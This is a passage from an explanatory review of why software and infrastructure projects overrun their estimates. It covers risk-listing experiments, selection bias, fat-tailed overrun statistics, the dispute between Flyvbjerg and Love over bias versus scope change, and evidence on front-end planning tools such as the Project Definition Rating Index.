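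Another explanation is that people name the worst risks first. When they come to estimate, they have just been thinking about a minor risk or struggling to find another, and may conclude that the project is fairly safe. In the Polish group with longer lists, 15 of 25 developers rated their first risk as high in severity, but only three rated their last one as high. Jørgensen compares this to an experiment in which people put a hand in cold water for a minute, then for a minute and a half, with the water warming slightly during the last half-minute. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial because it ended less painfully.

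Jørgensen considered Sanna and Schwarz's (2004) study of exam preparation perhaps the strongest earlier evidence for the effect. In it, students who thought of 12 ways to fail were more optimistic than those who thought of three. Sanna was also first author on *The Hourglass Is Half Full or Half Empty*, and the retractions of his later papers cast doubt on both studies. Jørgensen's own experiments are therefore important evidence, despite their weak statistics.

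These studies tested only quick lists of risks for simple systems. The developers in Ukraine typically spent 10 to 20 minutes on the exercise, and the longer search rarely found an important new risk. But a team that spends a week testing the connection to an old database might discover that the work will take 200 more hours, and would then almost certainly raise its estimate.

The order of the estimating steps may also matter. Jørgensen recommends first estimating the effort assuming no serious problems, then adding hours for each risk, and finally adding a margin for risks nobody has thought of. Suppose the basic work needs 200 hours, and there is a 30 percent chance of a database problem that would take another 100. The team adds 30 hours for that risk, and each further risk also raises the total. When people only read a list of risks and then guess, a long list can lower their estimate.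 Jørgensen had seen experienced managers work in the order he recommends, but his experiments did not test it.

### Which estimates become projects

Company records contain estimates only for projects that went ahead. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write that people are more likely to start a project if they are optimistic about the work it needs, citing Jørgensen's 2013 article on selection bias and effort overruns in software.

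The seven teams at the Norwegian consultancy gave estimates for Project A that averaged 1,409 hours, slightly more than the 1,340 it took. But the lowest estimate was 540 hours. If the teams had been rival firms and the client had chosen the lowest estimate, the project would have overrun by 148 percent. For Project B, the lowest estimate was 760 hours, and choosing it would have led to an overrun of less than 1 percent.

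This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because real clients also consider a firm's reputation, and a firm with a low estimate may work faster. Still, selection might help explain why developers underestimate large projects more than small tasks, since firms often compete for large projects, while a developer fixing a fault usually has no competitors.

### Forecasting the effect of AI tools

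Developers can also misjudge how much a new tool will help them. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers predicted that the tools would reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed that the tools had reduced it by 20 percent, but the tools had increased it by 19 percent. The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so finishing it did not correct their mistake. In early 2026, METR reported signs that newer tools were speeding developers up, but considered its new data unreliable, partly because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

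## Records of finished projects and the dispute over what causes overruns

Researchers can't build the same railway twice to compare a careful forecast with an optimistic one, so evidence about large projects comes mostly from records of their estimates and final costs. Researchers have collected thousands of these records and agree that early estimates tend to be too low, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about why.

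### How large overruns are

The best-known collection of records, which Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published in 2002, covers 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, with an average cost of $349 million. Of these projects, 86 percent cost more than the estimate at the decision to build, and the average overrun was 28 percent after adjusting for inflation. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) defends the collection against critics.

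The researchers included every project for which they could get reliable data, so the sample was not random. They argue that overruns in general are probably larger than in their sample, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of badly run ones have reasons to withhold figures. This is plausible, but researchers also seek out projects that went wrong. One study of highways in Utah deliberately included every project with an unusually large overrun, and one in Florida looked only at projects that were late and over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject both as unsuitable for comparison with their own data.

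Space missions overrun by more. In *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, Prince and Smart analyse 132 projects, mostly NASA's, and measure cost growth from an early review of what each mission has to do. Mean cost growth was 56.2 percent and the median was 35.1 percent. The best project came in 26.8 percent under its estimate, and the worst went 498.3 percent over, to nearly six times its estimate. Seventeen projects had no cost growth, and 18 at least doubled in cost.

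Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared IT projects with 22 other types, from roads to nuclear power. Percival summarises their figures in *When IT Projects Go Wild*. They cover 11,011 projects and measure overruns against the estimate at the final investment decision. Every Olympic Games went over budget, as did 97 percent of nuclear power projects, but only about 41 percent of the 5,360 IT projects did. But 18 percent of the IT projects went more than 50 percent over budget, and their average overrun was 453 percent, the highest average among the worst cases of any project type.

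### Means, medians and fat tails

If five projects overrun by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 340 percent, the median overrun is 20 percent and the mean is 80 percent. Four of the five overrun by less than the mean, which is high because of the one project that overruns by 340 percent. NASA's mean overrun is well above its median for the same reason.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found a mean cost overrun of 27 percent among 1,471 IT projects, but one in six of them overran by an average of 200 percent. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five sixths must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average. A manager who expects a 27 percent overrun will therefore overestimate the cost of most projects and underestimate the cost of the rest.

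Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) report in *Overspend?* that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun, but 18 percent went over budget by more than 25 percent. If costs had followed the thin-tailed distribution the researchers used for comparison, only about one project in a hundred would have fallen outside a range from 30 percent under budget to 25 percent over.

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Researchers often describe such a tail with a Pareto distribution. Let $R$ be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, and let $r_0$ be the point where the tail begins. Among projects in the tail, the chance that the ratio exceeds some higher value $r$ is

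$$P(R > r) = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a fatter tail. The comparison of project types put $\alpha$ at 0.92 for IT. If the tail begins at 1.5 times the estimate, 53 percent of the IT projects whose costs reach that point will cost at least three times their estimate, and 28 percent at least six times. With an $\alpha$ of 3, these figures would be 12.5 and 1.6 percent.

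If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the mean of this distribution is $\alpha r_0/(\alpha-1)$. If it is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average overrun never settles as researchers collect more projects, because sooner or later they find an overrun large enough to raise it again. The IT figures seem to follow this pattern. The mean overrun was 27 percent in the 2011 sample, while in the later comparison the worst 18 percent of projects alone would add about 82 percentage points to the mean. However, the two collections may differ in other ways.

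No project can cost an infinite amount, since its owner would run out of money or cancel it. The estimate of $\alpha$ also depends on relatively few extreme cases. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses overrun figures for 4,677 projects, of which 495 cost more than twice their estimate. Only part of the tail was too fat to have a finite mean. So it is safer to say that past IT projects give no reliable upper limit on what the next one could cost.

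Because cost growth has a fat tail, adding the median growth to every budget can leave an organisation short overall. Suppose a space agency has 100 missions, each estimated at $100 million, and adds the median growth of about 35 percent to each budget, for a total of $13.5 billion. If costs grow as they did on NASA's missions, about half the missions will stay within budget, but together they will cost around $15.6 billion, leaving the agency $2.1 billion short. Adding the mean instead would cover the expected total, but a single mission could still cost several times its budget.

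Prince and Smart tried to predict which of 69 missions would end up in the tail, using features such as initial cost, schedule and technical complexity. Their model flagged 18 missions as likely to double in cost. Seven of them did, as did ten others that the model had not flagged. Because the model missed most of the missions that doubled, an agency would be wise to keep part of its reserve for the whole portfolio instead of dividing it all among the missions.

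The Hubble Space Telescope shows how a project can end up in the tail. Its development cost grew by 274 percent after adjusting for inflation. Planners had expected to use existing hardware but could not. They had also expected the Space Shuttle to have ample spare capacity, so that engineers could save money by not worrying about weight. But the telescope became too heavy, and the engineers had to redesign it to be lighter. In such a project, one failed assumption can make several other parts more expensive.

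### How the baseline changes the overrun

Two people can use the same records for one project and report very different overruns. Consider an invented bypass with a short tunnel, with all amounts in millions at constant prices:

| Stage | Latest figure | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 200 | |
| Public consultation | 230 | Residents win a longer tunnel |
| Detailed ground survey | 270 | Soft clay requires deeper foundations |
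| Contract award | 280 | Bids come in higher than expected |
| Completion | 300 | A wet winter delays the work |

The overrun is 100 on an estimate of 200, or 50 percent, when measured from the decision to build, and 20 on 280, or 7 percent, when measured from contract award. Politicians approved the bypass on a badly misleading estimate, although the people who built it nearly kept to the later one.

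In real projects, too, the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Prince and Smart describe 13 recent NASA missions whose costs grew by 23.9 percent on average from the early review. Measured from the agency's later formal commitment, the same missions came in 2.7 percent under budget. In *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (2026), a review of the field, Andalib and Mills report that 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns had average cost increases of about 350 percent before implementation and about 45 percent during it.

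Sweden has some of the best evidence on when costs rise, because its government revises a national investment plan every four years. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024, revised 2025) tracked 292 road and rail investments from one plan to the next. Costs rose considerably during planning, but by only 7 percent on average between the go-ahead for construction and completion. Italian projects seem to be different. Eliasson cites a study in which large overruns occurred during construction, possibly because officials had set generous budgets that contractors could exploit.

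The measured increase in a project's cost also depends on how researchers adjust for inflation. Eliasson uses an index of construction costs, which rose by 15 percent between the 2018 and 2022 plans, while general prices rose by 7 percent. A road whose estimate rose by 15 percent would show no increase in his figures, but it would show an increase of about 7.5 percent if the estimate were adjusted only for general inflation.

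Decisions about which projects to leave out can make just as much difference. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that most transport projects came in close to their announced costs. In its main set of 542 projects, 34 percent went over budget. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the institute removed 56 projects with very large overruns and assumed no early overrun wherever early figures were missing. In a smaller set of 51 projects that the institute researched by hand, 65 percent went over, by an average of 52 percent. Removing extreme cases is sensible if they are typing errors, but with fat-tailed data it can remove most of what the study is meant to measure.

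### The dispute

Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes and complexity cause overruns, but argue that the root cause is human bias, both psychological and political. Planners know that designs change, that builders hit bad ground and that it rains, yet they allow too little for these things, either because they are overconfident or because they would lose their funding if they gave a realistic figure. On this account, a planner underestimates how much work the project will involve, the omitted work is later added as a change of scope, and the budget proves too small.

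Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a long attack on this view in 2018. They argue that projects evolve as designers learn more, so the early estimate is for a different project from the one built. They attribute overruns to scope changes and complexity, and deny any evidence for "the causal claims of delusion and deception". They also recommend measuring overruns from contract award, arguing that measuring from the decision to build inflates the figures. Lavagnon Ika and others have since joined Love in arguing that claims of bias are hard to substantiate. The exchange was unusually hostile. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called their opponents' findings "fake news", and Flyvbjerg and colleagues accused them of "statistical ineptitude".

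The two sides are closer on baselines than they appear. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that contract award is the right baseline for judging contractors, but not the decision to build. They also note that in one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget even when measured from the contract.

Some of the disagreement about causes is about wording. If the survey for the bypass finds soft clay, Love can say that the clay caused the overrun, and Flyvbjerg can reply that surveys often find bad ground, so the planner should have allowed for it. Both can be right. The substantive questions are whether the planner had reason to expect the clay, and whether he left it out of the estimate through ignorance, optimism or deliberate understatement.

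Flyvbjerg's version is also hard to refute, because almost any change of scope can count as underestimated scope. Andalib and Mills describe how a planned upgrade of an old Norwegian ski jump grew into two new hills and a large arena. An engineer pricing the upgrade could hardly have included the arena, though a finance ministry might have known that sports projects tend to grow.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, add a third explanation, the selection effect, which can produce overruns even if estimates are unbiased. They argue that a record of overruns can't prove that promoters lie, though they don't deny that promoters sometimes do.

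The explanations make different predictions, though testing them usually takes more than a list of estimates and final costs:

| Explanation | What the records should show | What else would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Overruns on most projects, including those where nobody gains from a low figure | Planners' private estimates, which should be as low as the published ones |
| Misrepresentation | Larger overruns where the promoter gains from approval and someone else pays | Planners' private estimates, which should be higher than the published ones |
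| Scope change and late discoveries | Overruns mainly on projects whose design or known ground conditions changed | The cost of building the original design |
| Selection | Larger overruns where officials rejected more of the proposals | New estimates for rejected proposals, which should be lower on average than the old ones |

### Lopsided errors and selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' main statistical argument is that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low. In their transport data, estimates were too low far more often, and chance would produce such an imbalance less than one time in a thousand. They add that the bias stayed constant over the 86 years their data cover.

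This test shows that the errors are not evenly scattered around zero, but honest errors can be uneven too, because costs can rise much further than they can fall. In the earlier example of five tasks that most likely take eight days each, a planner who adds up the most likely times will underestimate the total 97 percent of the time, even without being optimistic about any individual task.

Selection is another way to get lopsided errors. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, $X$ is a project's true payoff, which officials learn only after building it, and $Y$ is the predicted payoff. Predictions are right on average across all proposals, so $E(Y - X) = 0$. But if a better prediction makes approval more likely, then among approved projects

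$$E(Y - X \mid \text{approved}) > 0$$

The result holds even if politics and luck also influence officials' decisions, as long as the predictions have some effect. In the model, a government that reacts to overruns by demanding a higher predicted payoff will approve better projects on average, but the gap between prediction and outcome will widen.

Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether the effect could be large using 461 projects that had competed for places in Sweden's 2010–2021 plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create estimates, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of a plausible size, the selected projects had large average cost overruns, even though the simulation included no optimism or dishonesty.

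In the earlier example, identical projects each cost 100 and are estimated at 80, 100 or 120. If a buyer picks the project with the lowest estimate of five, it will go over budget 87 percent of the time, and the average overrun will be 22 percent. Flyvbjerg's transport projects went over budget 86 percent of the time, with an average overrun of 28 percent. The match is partly luck, and governments also choose roads for their benefits and for votes, which weakens selection on cost. But the example shows that picking low estimates can cause frequent overruns even when the estimates are unbiased, so the high share of overruns in the transport data is not proof of bias. The persistence of overruns over 86 years is not proof either, because officials may always have preferred projects that looked cheap.

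Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only from finished projects. If selection is at work and the errors are random, predictions should be less inflated for projects with high actual payoffs than for those with low ones, because a project with a high payoff would probably have won approval anyway, while a poor one needed an estimate that happened to be too favorable.

The same pattern can appear without any selection. Suppose a government builds every proposed road, and some turn out to be on bad ground that nobody expected. Those roads will have the lowest payoffs and the most inflated predictions.

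Selection can't produce overruns larger than the errors in the estimates, so it explains an average overrun of 20 or 30 percent better than it explains a space mission that costs six times its budget.

### Evidence of misrepresentation

The best evidence that planners sometimes lie is their own accounts. The transport scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters who told him they had repeatedly revised figures that did not satisfy their superiors. One had reluctantly raised the passenger forecast and lowered the cost estimate for a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. After the project went over budget and attracted fewer passengers than forecast, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. A planner later told Flyvbjerg and colleagues, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

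Prince gives a similar account of his own work at NASA. In 1996, senior managers told him and others to show how the agency could design, build and launch the telescope that became the James Webb for $1 billion. They knew that Hubble, which was smaller and simpler, had cost more than $3.3 billion to develop in 1996 dollars, but they wrote a report that called their costs "realistic and conservative". Without Prince's admission, a researcher looking at the low estimate might reasonably have attributed it to optimism.

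Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's claim that there is no evidence of deception is therefore wrong. But these accounts don't show how common deception is, because the people who gave them weren't a random sample. Published estimates can also be ambiguous. When NASA reviewed Hubble's cost growth, it found that the formulas behind the estimate left out past data showing that optics and guidance sensors were expensive. Someone may have removed the data to get a lower figure, or because they sincerely believed that Hubble would be different.

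If promoters lie to win other people's money, overruns should be larger when someone else pays. The study of 12 Norwegian projects gives this some support. About half of the projects had strong local promoters, and when the state paid for something a town would receive, the town often understated the costs or overstated the benefits. The first estimate for Oslo's opera house left out the changes to nearby roads that the building would require. The authorities later made these changes as a separate project, which cost more than the opera house.

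However, the researchers chose these 12 projects for their exceptionally high overruns. Projects that stayed on budget may have had eager local promoters just as often. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make the same criticism of the Utah highway study, which had too few ordinary projects for comparison. A study of misrepresentation would need to include projects that went well, and to compare projects whose promoters paid for overruns with projects whose promoters did not.

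Accurate estimates can be evidence against bias only if promoters stood to gain from making them too low. Paul Chapman found that Swedish road projects typically went over budget by 2.7 percent, and argues that this casts doubt on the idea that optimism and misrepresentation are endemic. But Eliasson notes that Chapman's figures concern late estimates. Once a road is in the plan, its promoters have little reason to hide its cost. They gain most from a low estimate before the road enters the plan, and Swedish costs rise most in the years after that.

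### Scope change and early commitment

Many researchers have asked people in the industry what causes overruns. Andalib and Mills reviewed 108 papers in depth and found that 66 relied on questionnaires or interviews, in which people mainly rated or ranked a list of possible causes. Such rankings are weak evidence for Love's side of the dispute. An engineer will remember the month when the design changed but may not know why the original estimate had no room for changes. The listed causes can also overlap. For example, "poor planning" can lead to "design changes", yet a respondent has to say which matters more.

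The distribution of cost increases across projects is better evidence of their cause. In Eliasson's Swedish data, the most common change between a project's first appearance in the plan and its readiness for construction was about zero. The average rose because a minority of projects became much more expensive. If every planner had understated costs by a fifth, whether deliberately or through optimism, most projects would have shown a clear increase. The pattern is more consistent with occasional large problems, such as bad ground or a major redesign, though it is also consistent with serious lying by a few promoters. Similarly, the typical public-sector IT project has no overrun, but a minority have very large ones.

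At NASA, by contrast, only 17 of the 132 projects avoided cost growth, and the median project's cost grew by 35 percent, so something was making most of the estimates too low. Among transport projects, 86 percent went over budget, which also suggests a widespread cause, whether optimism, misrepresentation or selection. Quite possibly, no single explanation fits every kind of project.

Some of the near-zero changes in the Swedish figures may come from estimates that nobody had updated. If officials carry an old estimate into the next plan without re-examining it, the project shows no change even if its true cost has risen. Outdated estimates can't be the whole explanation, though, because any hidden increases would have had to appear after the go-ahead, and costs then rose by only 7 percent on average.

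Eliasson's own explanation is that governments commit too early. A Swedish project needs three government decisions before construction starts, and in principle it can be dropped at any of them. In practice, each new plan usually removes only a few projects, and often none, even though the costs of some have risen sharply. In *The weak spot of infrastructure BCA*, Nilsson followed seven large Swedish road and railway projects that were completed despite costing far more than expected when the decision to build was made.

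Early commitment can also push costs up. A town whose cooperation the project needs can demand a new bridge or a longer tunnel, knowing that the government won't cancel. Designers have less reason to look for a cheaper route. Because promoters only have to get the project into the plan once, they also have more reason to understate its cost. Eliasson presents this account as a way of reconciling the two sides, since it includes both scope change and misrepresentation. His evidence shows clearly that costs rise after commitment, but not how much they would have risen if the government had been willing to cancel.

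Adding the same percentage to every early estimate would make the total budget more realistic, but it wouldn't change how the projects rank, and the government may still choose a road that only looks cheaper than another. Trafa (2025), the Swedish government's transport analysis agency, likewise warns against relying only on better estimates. It considers uncertainty in early figures inevitable and recommends that the government re-evaluate projects whose costs increase.

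That uncertainty has different sources, however. The clay under a road was already there when the politicians approved the first estimate, and they could have paid for more test holes before deciding. But no investigation at that stage would have revealed a town council's later request for a longer tunnel, because the council had not yet thought of it. The records seldom separate these two kinds of cost increase, although only the first is knowable complexity.

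## Comparisons of projects with more and less planning before the start

If projects overrun because planners investigate too little, for example by drilling too few test holes to find soft clay, then projects examined more closely before the start should have smaller overruns. Researchers have compared factories, Air Force buildings and space missions that had more or less early planning, and most of the comparisons favour more planning. But nobody assigned the planning at random, and in several cases it may have changed the estimate more than the final cost.

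### What front-end planning consists of

*Phase Gate Implementation of Project Definition Rating Index* (Breuker, 2018) describes three phases of front-end planning. A hospital that wants a new wing would first ask whether the wing makes sense, given its patients and its money. It would then decide what the wing must contain and how well it must perform. Finally, it would define the work in detail, for example by surveying the ground, checking the electricity supply and deciding how to hire a builder. After each phase, managers decide whether to continue the project.

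The argument for planning before the start is that changes become more expensive later. An architect can move an operating theatre on a drawing in an afternoon, but a builder who has already laid the floor has to break it up. Wang and Gibson (2002), in *Using PDRI for project risk management*, draw this as two curves, with the owner's influence falling as spending rises. The curves illustrate what people in the industry believe and are not based on measurements.

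Front-end planning could reduce overruns in at least three ways. It could raise the estimate by uncovering work that the planners had missed, or lower the final cost by preventing late changes. It could also lead owners to cancel the worst projects at the end of a phase, which keeps them out of the records of finished projects. A researcher who has only the overruns of finished projects can't tell which of these happened.

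### How the index scores a project

The Construction Industry Institute is a research organisation at the University of Texas at Austin whose members include owners and contractors. It developed the Project Definition Rating Index for industrial plants in 1996 and a version for buildings in 1999. The buildings version has 64 elements, such as the choice of site and the mechanical design. The planning team rates each element from 1 (completely defined) to 5 (incomplete or poorly defined), or 0 if it doesn't apply. Each rating adds points, with more for the elements that matter most, up to a total of 1,000. A lower score means the project is better defined. In *Front End Planning* (2006), the institute calls a score below 200 highly desirable.

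Wang and Gibson's *Pre-Project Planning and Its Practice in Industry* lists the points for eight of the index's elements. Suppose a town council wants a new library and has agreed on a complete statement of its objectives. It has listed the rooms it needs but has not considered renovating the old library, though planners should consider this according to the index's notes. It has two sites in mind but has barely compared them.

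| Element | Points for a rating of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | The library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building use | 1 | 12 | 23 | 33 | 44 | Rated 3: 23 points |
| Site selection | 1 | 8 | 15 | 21 | 28 | Rated 4: 21 points |
| Statement of objectives | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 15 | Rated 1: 1 point |

The library scores 45 out of a possible 87 points on these elements. If the council looks into renovation, rules it out and chooses a site, the score falls to 3. The team would rate the other 61 elements in the same way and add up the points.

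The institute set the points through workshops at which experienced project managers, architects and engineers judged how much each element mattered. It did not derive them from records of which gaps had led to overruns.

The score sheet shows a team which parts of a project are poorly defined, but the team still has to define them. If it rates ground conditions 5, somebody still has to drill to find out what lies under the site. Wang and Gibson's 2002 paper describes a team planning a $10 million upgrade of a courthouse's electrical and mechanical systems. The team turned its poorly defined elements into a list of risks and assigned members to deal with them. If the index reduces overruns, it probably does so through follow-up work like this, so a team that fills in the sheet only because headquarters requires it can expect little benefit.

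### Projects scored after they were finished

The institute's early evidence comes from a study by Gibson and Hamilton, *Analysis of Pre-Project Planning Effort and Success Variables for Capital Facility Projects* (1994). The study predates the index, so they used a separate measure of planning effort. Their sample included refineries, power stations and chemical plants, worth $3.4 billion in total. Wang and Gibson report that facilities with more planning did better on cost and schedule, came closer to their intended output, and spent less on scope changes.

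Cho and Gibson then tested the building version of the index on 33 finished projects. Dicks (2016), in *Scope Definition of Air Force Design and Construction Projects*, reports that the projects with better scores did significantly better on cost, schedule and change orders, which are agreed changes to a contract. Cho and Gibson did not choose the projects at random, and the projects were scored after the work was complete.

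Wang and Gibson studied a larger set of 62 industrial projects and 78 buildings, worth about $5 billion. They asked people who had worked on each project to think back to just before detailed design and rate how well they had defined each element. Projects that scored 200 or less had smaller overruns on average than those that scored more. Among the industrial projects, the scores accounted for 23 percent of the variation in cost overruns. So even if the index measures planning perfectly, it leaves most of the differences in overruns unexplained. Wang and Gibson mention other causes, including strikes, market conditions and poor contract documents.

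People probably can't rate their old plans fairly once they know how the project ended. Suppose a factory project ran 30 percent over budget because the pipes didn't fit the equipment. If a researcher later asks the manager how well his team had defined the piping, he will probably say "badly", even if everyone was satisfied with it at the time. This would produce a link between scores and overruns even if planning had no effect. Forgetfulness would instead hide part of any real link by adding random errors to the scores, but hindsight bias seems the more serious problem here.

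The organisations also volunteered their projects. A company that was proud of its planning may have offered the projects where careful planning had helped and left out those where it hadn't.

The separate elements give some idea of which gaps matter. In their later paper, Wang and Gibson compared the 11 of 78 buildings that came in under budget with the rest. The teams on those 11 reported better definition on 15 of the 64 elements. The largest difference was in the program statement, which sets out how the building's spaces must perform and relate to each other. For industrial projects, the list of elements included surveys and soil tests. Planners can improve both before the start, so these are good candidates for knowable complexity.

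The list included the statement of objectives, which can add only 15 points to the score, but not building use, which can add up to 44. Nearly every team had defined building use well, with an average rating of 1.3, so it could hardly distinguish good projects from bad ones. The weights may therefore be a poor guide to where a team should spend its time. The buildings' cost estimates and schedules were among the worst-defined elements. No element distinguished the buildings that did well on schedule from those that did badly.

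The same problem with hindsight affects other findings from the institute. Its 2006 publication reports that projects whose team members agreed more on their objectives did almost 10 percent better on cost and over 16 percent better on schedule. But people may well remember having agreed if the project went smoothly. *Front End Planning for Industrial Projects* (2022) used data from 32 industry experts and linked cost growth to poorly defined procurement, equipment and labour costs, among other things. It also lists scope creep, the gradual addition of work, but this is closer to a description of cost growth than to a gap planners could have spotted beforehand.

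### Air Force projects that used the index

The US Air Force began using the index in about 2008, and its records allow a better comparison because teams filled in the index while they were still planning. Dicks compared 100 construction projects that used the index with 163 that didn't. The projects were all in the United States, dated from 2009 to 2014, and cost $3.9 billion in total.

| | Used the index | Did not use it |
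|---|---|---|
| Average cost growth after contract award | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Largest cost growth | 13% | 23% |
| Average schedule growth after contract award | 14.2% | 22.0% |
| Average gap between budget and contract price, in either direction | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| Contracts that exceeded the budget by more than 5% | 16.0% | 14.9% |

On a $20 million contract, the difference in cost growth is about half a million dollars. The Air Force sets aside 5 percent for unexpected costs. The average project that used the index stayed within this reserve, while the average project that didn't went over it. Chance would rarely produce the differences in average cost and schedule growth, but it could easily have produced the small difference in how close budgets were to contract prices.

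The two groups were similar in size, duration and type of contract. The only relevant difference was that recreation and welfare buildings, which tend to have more cost growth, made up 11 percent of the group without the index and only 2 percent of the other. But this can't explain much of the 2.4-point difference in cost growth between the groups. Even if these buildings' costs grew by ten percentage points more than other buildings' did, the difference in mix would account for less than one point.

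Timing is harder to rule out because Dicks did not compare the groups by year. The Air Force made the index mandatory from its 2011 building programme, so the projects without it probably include more of the earlier ones. Construction prices were falling in parts of that period, and a builder who bid very low to get work has good reason to ask for more money later. Dicks also removed extreme outliers, some of which may have been real projects that went badly wrong.

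The comparison between budget and contract price is the most relevant to the planning fallacy, because Congress approves the project based on the budget. The index made no clear difference in this comparison. This may be partly because bids depend on how badly builders need the work, which planners can't learn by studying the site or the floor plan. But if planners had been leaving out a lot of work, and using the index had led them to include it, their budgets should have come noticeably closer to the bids.

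The index may also have reduced measured cost growth without saving any money. If it led teams to include more of the work in the original contract, the contract price would rise and later additions would shrink. A contract price only 2.3 percent higher would be enough to lower cost growth from 5.9 to 3.5 percent with no change in the final bill. This would still help an owner who wants a reliable contract price.

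Breuker used Dicks's data on 96 projects, all of which had used the index at least once, to look for the best way of using it. If the index prevents overruns, one might expect teams that used it earlier or more often to do better. He ran 62 statistical tests and got 16 significant results. He set aside eight because a project's length is used to calculate its schedule growth, and three because they repeated other results. The remaining five showed no consistent pattern, and chance alone would produce about three significant results in 62 tests.

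Projects worth at least $8 million did worse if their teams had used the index three times. Managers may have arranged the extra sessions because they were already worried about those projects. Cost and time grew slightly less on projects that used the index earlier, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance. Breuker compared only 13 projects that used it early with 13 that used it late, so he could easily have missed a real benefit.

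The Air Force was also using the index later than the institute advises. The institute recommends a session after each of the three planning phases, all before design begins. The Air Force held its sessions during planning, during design and just before inviting bids, so only the first fell within front-end planning. Dicks adds that several Air Force managers said some teams held sessions without the whole team or without looking seriously for risks. The benefit he measured may therefore be smaller than a well-run programme would achieve. The Air Force could have tested the index more convincingly by introducing it first at half of its bases, chosen at random.

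### Planning just before the contract

Lines, Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *Planning in Construction*, tested a shorter method, in which the owner and the chosen contractor work through the project together before they sign the contract. The researchers compared projects planned this way with a control group in which the contractor went straight to signing. The method reduced cost growth by up to 54 percent and schedule growth by up to 70 percent. The usual reductions were presumably smaller.

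Lines and colleagues measured cost growth from the initial contract, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a contractor offers to do a job for $10 million, but it will cost $11 million. If the owner and contractor sign at once, the cost grows by 10 percent. If they plan together first, notice half a million dollars of missing work and sign for $10.5 million, the cost grows by 4.8 percent. Planning has more than halved the measured growth, although the owner pays $11 million either way.

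The owner in this example learns about the extra half million while he can still cancel, but the overrun is just as large as before when measured against the figure he used to choose the contractor. The method is also meant to transfer risk to the contractor. If it does, the work may still cost more than expected, but the contractor pays the difference and the owner records no cost growth.

Moving the baseline in the middle of a project has an even larger effect. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, whose cost had grown by $1 billion when NASA replanned it in 2006, and by another $500 million when NASA set a new baseline in 2009. A government audit published the next year listed its cost growth as zero.

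Some of the evidence for front-end planning uses a baseline set before the contract. Dicks reports that Cho and Gibson measured cost growth from the engineer's estimate, and that Wang did too. In both studies, however, people scored the projects afterwards, a weakness that Dicks's comparison avoids. Because the studies have different faults but agree on the direction of the effect, it is more likely that early planning does reduce overruns somewhat. The size of the effect is much less certain. *Investigating the Effect of Front-End Planning in Fast-Track Delivery Systems* (Sindhu, 2016) cites the institute's figures for possible savings, which are about 20 percent of cost and up to 39 percent of time. The Air Force's difference of 2.4 percentage points in cost growth does not support savings on that scale.

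### Promises made before the planning

Politicians sometimes announce a project's cost before anyone has planned it properly. *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Terrill, Coates and Danks, 2016) examined the results for Australia's roads and railways. The Grattan Institute, which employed the three researchers, calls an announcement premature when a politician promises a road, bridge or railway without a funding commitment, often shortly before an election.

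The institute looked at 836 projects planned or built since 2001 and worth at least A$20 million each. Together they cost A$28 billion more than governments had first told taxpayers. The Forrest Highway in Western Australia cost more than five times what politicians had promised. In Rail Express' *Politics key cause of $28 billion in transport overspending*, Terrill says that politicians announced 32 percent of the projects early, and these accounted for 74 percent of the value of the overruns. On average, a project announced early contributed about six times as much to the total overrun as one that wasn't. The institute found much the same in *The rise of megaprojects* (2020), where about a third of projects accounted for more than three quarters of the overruns.

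This large difference is good evidence that cost figures produced before the planning are unreliable, but weaker evidence that better planning would have made the roads cheaper. Terrill measures overruns from the first promised cost. When a project is announced prematurely, that figure comes before most of the planning, while for other projects it comes later and rests on more work. Projects announced early may also be larger or more political.

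The unreliable figures still matter because governments act on them. Terrill points out that politicians and the public treat an announcement as a commitment, and two thirds of the prematurely announced projects are eventually built. Early commitment can push costs up further, as Eliasson argues it does in Sweden.

The Grattan Institute examined 51 projects worth more than A$100 million each and could attribute only 11 percent of the overruns directly to changes of scope, which politicians might give as the reason a road cost more than its early price. The rest had other causes, which could include work that the road had always needed but nobody had priced. Front-end planning is meant to find such omissions.

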